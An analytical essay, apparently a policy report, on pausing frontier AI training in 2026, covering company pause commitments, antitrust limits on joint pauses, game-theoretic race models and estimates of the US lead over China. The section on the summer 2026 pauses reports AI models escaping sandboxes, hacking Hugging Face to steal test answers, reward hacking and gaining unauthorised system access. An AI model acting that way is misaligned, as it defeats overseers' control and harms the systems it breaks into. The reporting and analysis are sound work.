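Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that a company should be honest about its limits rather than make a commitment it won't keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still see a loss, because a pause would have shown the world that the company thought the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies carrying on would get much less attention. They also argue that a company which blames competition should push harder for regulation. Anthropic partly did this in June, when it called for coordination.

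### The pauses of summer 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its promise, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get onto the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Those models didn't have to break out, because an outside tester had left the internet connection open by mistake. Days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test.

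Most of what the companies paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company | What it paused | For how long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
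| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August | An automatic detector for escape attempts, and human review of some environments |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Over by 31 August | Stricter rules for the testers |

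Each company ended its pause once it had fixed particular weaknesses in its security, and each judged for itself whether the fixes were good enough. Neither had solved alignment, as Pachocki wrote within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, and says the security work delayed its frontier research.

Even short pauses can be useful. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Some let a model earn its reward by cheating. As an experiment, the company later trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe. The company thinks its repairs may have prevented worse incidents,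 and that the flaws it missed may have contributed to those that occurred.

These events also complicate the argument about binding promises, because a written promise seems to have mattered less than the shock of the incidents. OpenAI still had a policy of pausing work on models that reached its "critical" level of danger until it had better controls, and on 7 August it decided that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level in hacking. Anthropic had dropped its own commitment. Yet both companies paused for a few weeks and then resumed most of their work.

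Outsiders learned about the pauses only when the companies chose to tell them. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks. A rival or foreign government could not have relied on either company's public statements to know what was running.

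### Whether a conditional promise costs anything

A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others agree. It can enjoy a reputation for caution while it continues at full speed, and if no agreement comes, it can blame its rivals.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed a way to test whether the company with the best model is sincere about wanting a slowdown. It should let everyone else use the model but stop using it for its own frontier research. Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. The proposal is still an example of a sacrifice that a leading company could make without waiting for a treaty.

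Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the employees' statement for its mild language. He wrote that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, someone would close it immediately. He would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". The blogger who reprinted the statement agreed with much of this but replied that the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. The mild wording let people sign who think it's too early to slow down. This made the number of signatures more impressive, but a signature doesn't show that someone wants a slowdown now.

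The best reply to critics is that someone has to state conditions for a pause before others can meet them. Anthropic has published its conditions, so critics can hold it to them if OpenAI, Google and a Chinese developer ever offer a pause it can verify. Until then, critics can fairly judge the companies by how much money and staff time they put into verification. Anthropic has promised to do verification research, but its 2026 statements give no budget for it.

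The statement may also influence governments more than the companies. One commenter who sometimes speaks to policymakers said public statements like this make it politically easier for them to act. Another doubted it would work, because current US policy is not to hand important decisions to international bodies. That commenter compared the statement to the physicists' letters against nuclear weapons, which had little effect.

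### Who gains from rules on rivals

Market leaders often benefit from rules that hold every company in place. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June paper came days after the company reportedly filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A coordinated pause could preserve such a company's position and reduce what it must spend to keep up. Altman's forum could also help OpenAI if access to American technology became the reward for following rules that American companies helped write.

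Lehane answers that federal safety rules should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable systems, not to start-ups or smaller developers. He adds that these laboratories now largely write their own rules, so public standards would take power from them. That depends on who drafts the standards. His reply is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI wants to burden small competitors, but a weaker one to the charge that a pause would protect the leaders from the companies just behind them, because those companies would be under the same rules.

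Both companies were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings when they announced their training pauses (Fortune, 2026). Investors may like a company that looks responsible, but they also dislike delays, so we can infer little about the companies' motives from the timing. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and having someone other than the companies decide when a pause begins and ends would guard against the self-interest.

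### Whether antitrust law forbids a pact

Companies might break American law by agreeing to pause together, even if they sincerely wanted to. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements among competitors to limit output are a standard example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a coordinated pause looks much like such an agreement.

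He applies this to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the problem is under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low, because there is no agreement.
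- If each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can trigger pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still risky.
- If the companies sign a formal pact with one another, a court might condemn it outright.

Features such as firm commitments, verification and penalties would make a pact work, but they would also prove in court that an agreement existed. A safety defence might well fail. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition among engineers would endanger the public. A judge might treat catastrophic risks differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

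By this standard, the training pauses of summer 2026 carried little legal risk, because each company appears to have decided independently after its own security failures. A joint plan for future pauses would carry more risk. Felstead thinks fear of lawsuits discourages even cooperation that the courts might allow.

Some politicians want the companies to make an agreement anyway. On 4 September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on the companies to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). Such a framework could easily become the sort of pact Felstead considers most dangerous. He notes that state attorneys general could sue over it even if federal officials chose not to.

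Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by explaining which safety agreements they would accept. Felstead's cleanest solution, which he thought unlikely to happen soon, is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the employees had a sound legal reason to address their request to the government instead of negotiating a pause among themselves.

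### Objections from people who want speed

Some opponents don't want the option to slow down at all. Howard would rather open up recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it down, because he fears that one company will gain too much power. Others object that every month of delay postpones cures and economic growth. A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

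The companies share much of this optimism. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity, which helped people live longer and earn more. They reply that having the option to slow down delays nothing, and that they would use it only if safety work fell behind. An OpenAI employee who signed the statement told his accelerationist followers that he wanted to eliminate death and disease as much as they did, and that he would fight any attempt to make a pause permanent.

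He may not be able to stop it. People who fear a permanent pause can reasonably ask what would end one, and Anthropic itself says any credible agreement must specify this. Pachocki's shared safety bars would do so, but nobody has written them yet.

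## Whether racing serves a country's own interest

The leading companies say they would slow down if their rivals did. A government that made the same promise would have a reason to break it if it gained more from racing alone than from both countries holding back. Advocates of speed usually assume that it would, and conclude that each country should race whatever the other does. Many supporters of a halt assume that a country would rather stop if it knew its rival would stop too. Which assumption fits the United States and China depends on what each stands to gain or lose by racing or stopping.

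### When restraint becomes the better choice

Suppose two countries each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. Winning a race is worth 10 to a country, losing it 2, and a catastrophe −10 to each. If both hold back, each gets 6. Unless there is a catastrophe, a country that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do. The numbers are invented, and the table shows one country's average payoff.

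| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Both hold back | It races, rival holds back | Both race | It holds back, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 6 | 8 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 6 | 6 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| 30% | 6 | 4 | 1.2 | −1.6 |
| 50% | 6 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

At a 10% risk, racing gets a country 8 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 4.4 instead of 0.8 if its rival races, so it should race either way. Both countries therefore race and get 4.4 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't help by themselves, because each country gains by breaking its own.

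At a 30% risk, racing against a rival that holds back brings only 4, so a country that trusts its rival will hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, because racing brings 1.2 and holding back brings −1.6. Shared restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable. This is a trust game, or stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

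The game changes at a risk of 20%. This threshold is the gain from winning instead of sharing restraint (10 − 6) divided by the difference between victory and catastrophe (10 + 10). If a catastrophe were worth −90, the game would change at 4%. If it were no worse than losing the race, the game would change only at 50%. People who agree on the risk can therefore disagree about racing because they differ on how bad the outcomes are.

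The payoff for losing doesn't affect that threshold, but the worse it is, the more confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. At a 30% risk, it must be at least 58% confident. If losing were worth −8, it would need to be 76% confident. Fear of a Chinese victory can therefore start a race even when both countries would prefer to stop.

In this table, a country never gains by holding back alone, because the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. It could gain if a second racer added to the danger. For example, if one racer creates a 30% risk, the other country does better to stay out when joining would raise the risk above 47.5%.

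### RAND's model of the race to AGI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice of whether to race in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, an American research institute. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country develops AGI first and receives a value F, while the other receives S. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability q, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

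When both are careful, each can expect (F + S)/2. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − q)F + qS − c. Accelerating alone therefore pays if

(0.5 − q)(F − S) > c.

If this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, which is the trust game above. With F = 10, S = 2 and q = 0.25, a country gains 2 by accelerating, so shared care is stable if c is above 2. If acceleration improved the odds only slightly (q = 0.4), c would only need to be above 0.8.

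Under the model's baseline strategy, one country still builds AGI and gets the larger prize, so the model is better evidence about a shared slowdown than about a prohibition. The model also subtracts c from both countries' payoffs whenever either accelerates, even if the careful one builds AGI first. This assumption guarantees that a country should accelerate if its rival does.

Abraham and colleagues then let the game run for many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary progress. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and g how much more a country earns per round from shared care than from accelerating alone. If each country must stick to one strategy, shared care is stable when

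g > ((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − q)(F − S) − c].

Suppose the term in square brackets is 1, so that the temptation to accelerate exceeds the danger by 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, g must exceed 0.11. At 50%, g must exceed 1. In this case cooperation gets harder as AGI approaches, which is a reason to negotiate early. If the danger exceeds the temptation, the term is negative and cooperation gets easier instead. At present g may well be negative, because companies with better models attract more customers.

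Countries that can react to each other can also both be careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely in any one round, this threat is enough to keep both careful, as long as each country does better in the meantime when both are careful than when both race. The threat works only if each country can detect that the other has accelerated.

The paper concludes that incentives will continue to favour acceleration until governments build ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. The equations alone don't establish this, because the model contains no estimates of F, S or c. A better argument for the conclusion is that, in either game, a country will want to accelerate if it expects its rival to.

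### When a moratorium is in each country's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a similar model. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. In the model, each country can race or pause. Pausing removes the danger from a country's own work, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both countries lose C, which can be larger than 1.

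Racing also gives a country a boost of 0.15 in capability. The better-placed country usually wins, but a term σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), let B = (1 − s)/σ, and let P be the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. A country should pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

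It should pause even if the rival races when

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

The two conditions, applied to each country, produce four "worlds":

- **Preemption.** Catastrophe seems too cheap to deter either country, and both race.
- **Trust.** Each country will pause if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, but the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.
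- **Safe Harmony.** The costs are so high that both countries pause without having to trust each other.

The table uses these equations to give the value of C in four cases. A value of 1.6 means that a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

| Case | Only a race is stable below | A mutual pause is stable from | A mutual pause is the only stable outcome from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal capabilities, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
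| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One country 0.2 ahead | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

In the last case, only the leader pauses if C is between 1.4 and 3.6. A lead thus makes the leader more willing to pause but its rival less willing. It also reduces the need for trust. Once C is high enough to deter the country behind, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, so both pause without needing assurances. Equally capable rivals don't both pause without assurances until C reaches 8.9.

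A threshold of 1.6 for C is low if catastrophe means human extinction. The 15% risk matters at least as much. It comes from surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and these are a loose basis for a single number. If racing carried only a 5% risk but gave the same boost in speed, a pause between equally capable rivals would not be stable until C reached 6.8. The model rules out this case by assuming that a less dangerous race is also slower, which lowers the threshold to 2.9.

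Governments act on the dangers they perceive, and the paper argues that their perceptions are shifting in favour of a moratorium. It cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged possible catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and the network of safety institutes that ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. Most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan set out to remove rules that slow AI down. The evidence shows that governments can start to take the danger more seriously, but it gives little reason to think that the US government now considers that danger worse than losing to China.

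### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind a race and argue that these same assumptions make racing dangerous in three ways. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and put survival first.

The first is war. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it can defeat that power's nuclear deterrent. China would therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this risk in only three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The project might stay secret, but its use of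 power and chips would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

Spying makes this worse. If China can steal the research, it can keep up with an American project with little effort. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control of the system. Slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. That leap would leave little time to develop new ways to control the system, and a system that escaped would be able to defeat the world's armed forces. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system could also overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

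A government that cares only about survival could still choose to build superintelligence. In one example, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling its own system. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. The United States should then build, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% risk. But if an agreement cut China's chance of building one to less than 10%, the United States would do better to hold back.

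They conclude that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", their name for the trust game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that cooperates alone gets 0. With those numbers, a country should cooperate if it is more than 11% confident that the other will, so even poor verification could be enough. If both cooperating were worth only 3 to each, a country would have to be more than 50% confident. The claim that verification can be "far from perfect" therefore depends on cooperation being much better than a race.

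Their argument is strongest against people who want a decisive advantage over China, as Aschenbrenner does. It is weaker against officials who want the world to buy American technology and against Anthropic, which sees AI as a continuing contest, because neither assumes one country will suddenly be able to disarm the other. The threat of war may also be smaller than they suggest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that governments would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology they might still regard as science fiction. But they think an intelligence explosion that was clearly under way could change a government's mind.

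### What rivals know about each other

In the first formal model of a race to AI, presented in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), information is a danger. Several teams can each go faster by taking fewer precautions. Only the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. An enmity of 0.4 means that a rival's safe victory is 40% as bad as a disaster (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021).

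Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader has an advantage d and a chance v of avoiding disaster if it wins. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. The team behind can overtake by cutting its precautions until its own chance of avoiding disaster is just below v − d, which is then its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)v. It will accept second place only if v is no more than d/e, so the leader can't take more care than that without being overtaken.

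With an advantage of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can take only enough precautions for a 25% chance of avoiding disaster. With the same advantage but an enmity of 1, meaning the teams regard defeat as no better than disaster, that chance falls to 10%. If advantage and enmity are both 0.4, the leader can take enough precautions to be completely safe.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that, overall, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another. More teams and more enmity between them can also raise it, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In the paper's model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use what they know to overtake a rival but not to reward one for slowing down. The finding about information may therefore not count against the transparency that other proposals require.

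Information can help when rivals are able to respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can each stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. The result also depends on whether each firm thinks its rival is rational or will never stop:

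- With little trust, the firms always race to disaster.
- With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop. Much faster news solves this problem.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Under its pacing strategy, the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then waits, while the follower races until it catches up. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. If the United States led, pacing would require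 it to pause before China did, which would be politically very difficult. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think both models might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### A deal before anyone knows who will win

Countries that can't agree to stop racing might still agree on what the winner will do. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of having all of them. The deal has to come early, because a country that has already won has no reason to share.

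Suppose a country values a share of the world's resources at its square root, so that a quarter of the total is worth half as much as the whole. A country with a 50% chance of winning everything would then accept any guaranteed share above 25%. Two such countries would both be satisfied with just over 25% each, which leaves almost half of the resources to bargain over.

| Chance that the leader wins | Least the leader will accept | Least the rival will accept | Left to bargain over |
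|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

On this reasoning, if faster US progress widens the American lead, a deal becomes harder to reach because the likely winner is clearer. If China keeps pace, each country's odds of winning stay the same, but they have less time to negotiate. Aschenbrenner would offer terms only once China was certain to lose. China would then accept almost anything, but the US would have little reason to offer much.

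The danger of a race makes a deal more plausible, even late in the race. If racing carried no risk of catastrophe, a leader with a 99% chance of winning would accept a deal only if it got about 98% of the gains. If there were also a 20% chance that the race would destroy everything, the same leader would accept about 63%. It would have this reason to make a deal until it had safely built superintelligence.

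Enforcement is the main problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that binding agreements between countries are difficult today, but think advanced AI might one day help enforce them. The deal is therefore most attractive when it is hardest to enforce. A written promise would not restrain a country that had become far stronger than the others, so the losing country would need leverage over the winning project before it succeeded.

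They also warn that treaties can take years to negotiate and that superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make negotiations much faster. In the earlier calculation, negotiators had until month A + L if the leader stopped at the dangerous capability. A power-sharing deal may have an earlier deadline, because the winner could become obvious before anyone reaches that capability.

### What decides the disagreement

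The models give largely similar results. A country should race if catastrophe is unlikely or not much worse than defeat, while shared restraint becomes stable if catastrophe is likely or terrible enough. None of the models shows which case matches the real world. Abraham and colleagues leave open how harmful acceleration would be, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes a 15% risk, and Katzke and Futerman derive the danger from their opponents' assumptions. A government that trusts its alignment research can therefore put a low risk into any of these models and conclude that it should race.

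The two models differ more deeply on whether one country's caution reduces the danger. It doesn't in RAND's model, because a single accelerating country is enough to endanger both. In the moratorium model, the risk depends on the winner's precautions, so caution helps if the careful country wins, as it may. This is why the moratorium model allows a country to pause while its rival races.

The other important input is how much better it is to win than to come second. If China can copy American work quickly, coming second isn't so bad and racing gains a country less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that people may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. (Agreement among the critics is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dung also worked on the moratorium model and the paper about the triple risk.)

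The two-country models assume that each government decides for its whole country. But American companies also race one another, so the US government would need the authority to restrain them before it could promise restraint to another country.

Leaders also have interests of their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that elections every four years can lead presidents to favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. A president might get the credit for an AI breakthrough while a successor faced the consequences. Concentrated power may also attract a leader who expects to hold it, although Katzke and Futerman count it as a cost to the nation.

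Finally, each government may be wrong about the other. Suppose that in the first table Washington puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and Beijing at 30%. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too. Convincing only the more cautious government of the danger therefore would not prevent a race.

Two governments that both fear catastrophe can also race by mistake. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They think the claim that it is racing comes largely from American sources, including technology companies with an interest in spreading it. At a 30% risk in the first table, an American president who wrongly put the chance of Chinese restraint at 40% would choose to race, which would give China a reason to race too.

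## How large the US lead is and how long it may last

The larger the US lead over China in AI, the longer the United States could hold back without falling behind. Published estimates from 2026 put the lead at anywhere from a couple of weeks to about a year, and estimates based on chips are higher.

Most of these estimates measure the time since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. A government that wants to use its lead needs to know how long China will take to match today's best American models. These two periods are equal only if China improves as fast as the United States did.

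Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this gap is a rough estimate of China's lag. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024. A developer improving at that rate could need about seven months, rather than the four months of the current lag, to gain 8 points and match today's best closed models.

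### Ratings and percentages

Stanford's 2026 AI Index uses a rating from Arena, a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the US lead on this rating fell from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was then 2.7% ahead of China's Dola-Seed 2.0.

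The first figure is probably a mistake. If 39 points is 2.7%, the top score is about 1,450, and a gap of 1,300 would have put the best Chinese model of 2023 not far above zero. 1,300 was more likely the American model's whole score. The second figure, 39 points, is plausible. On this kind of scale, it means people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

The 2.7% figure means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave the gap in points unchanged but cut the percentage gap to 1.6%. By Stanford's own percentages, the gap has grown slightly since February 2025, when it was 1.7%.

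Other percentage estimates of the gap also can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores rise. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. These figures suggest that China is catching up.

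### Counting the months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights were released. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so part of the gap between open and closed models has nothing to do with China.

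The measured lag depends heavily on the date chosen. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, and counting from then gives a lag of only 52 days. More generally, if China had one developer, which released a model every six months and was always two months behind on release day, its lag would grow from two months to eight before each new release and would average five.

Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 on its separate Intelligence Index, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the model at 46 or 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from version to version, which probably explains the lower score.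 Raschka used an index designed for comparisons over time, which avoids this problem.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger gap. In May, it judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used non-public questions. The table compares DeepSeek's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on some of CAISI's tests.

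| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition maths) | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software engineering, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |

In the first three rows both models get nearly everything right, so the tests can no longer separate them. Developers may also have trained their models on public test questions, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports this explanation, since it puts open models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones.

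CAISI tested DeepSeek's model before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that, until that release, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Many people then lowered their estimates, but by different amounts. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, cut its estimate from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put the gap at at least four months and more likely six. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", and the headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

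### Why one number is not enough

People who disagree about Kimi K3 may have used it for different work. In tests of front-end code, which controls what users see on a website, people preferred it to every American model. But it solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90% (The Decoder reports both results).

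For the question of pace, hacking matters more than web design. A joint British and American evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the best recent models. On a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The British institute also tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that it lagged by 4.3 months on narrow hacking tasks and by almost seven months on a complete attack with many steps.

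Chinese models are harder to judge when they are distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of American models. According to thezvi, Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled" and probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. Distillation could also explain why it is weak at hacking, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking and so offer less to copy. A company that relies on copying can stay close behind the leader without being able to take the lead, so if American companies stopped releasing better models, China might need longer to advance than its present lag suggests.

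The measurements also miss models that companies haven't released. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 but released no comparable model to the public until June. If American companies held back their best models two months longer than Chinese companies did, estimates of the US lead based on public models would be two months too low. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual difference.

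Even a careful index has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its index gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 141.0 to 147.2. At a rate of 14 points a year, that range equals about five months of progress.

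### Chips, rented computing and electricity

China's ability to keep up depends heavily on compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 12% of the world's total. According to IFP projections cited by Astral Codex Ten, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. These ratios imply that, with smuggling, about two-thirds of China's new compute would come from smuggled chips. The bureau responsible for stopping the smuggling has about $50 million a year for its work on chips, which experts consider too little.

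China's own factories can't yet fill the gap. Huawei's output is projected to fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. That could happen without Huawei making fewer chips, if Nvidia doubles its output. SMIC still lacks EUV machines, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says the Chinese expect catching up in chip production to take about ten years.

Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. Renting chips abroad doesn't require smuggling, and most estimates of the compute inside China leave these chips out.

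Electricity is less of a constraint for China. *The Weakest Link*, by the American advocacy group ARI, estimates that US data centres used 184–231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones 140. This gap is much smaller than the gap in AI chips, partly because data centres also do a lot of work other than AI. China uses about twice as much electricity in total as the US, so the share that goes to data centres is roughly a third of the American share. China also processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023, and ARI warns that American data centres depend on these materials for parts such as the magnets in cooling systems.

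### From the H200 decision to the November rule

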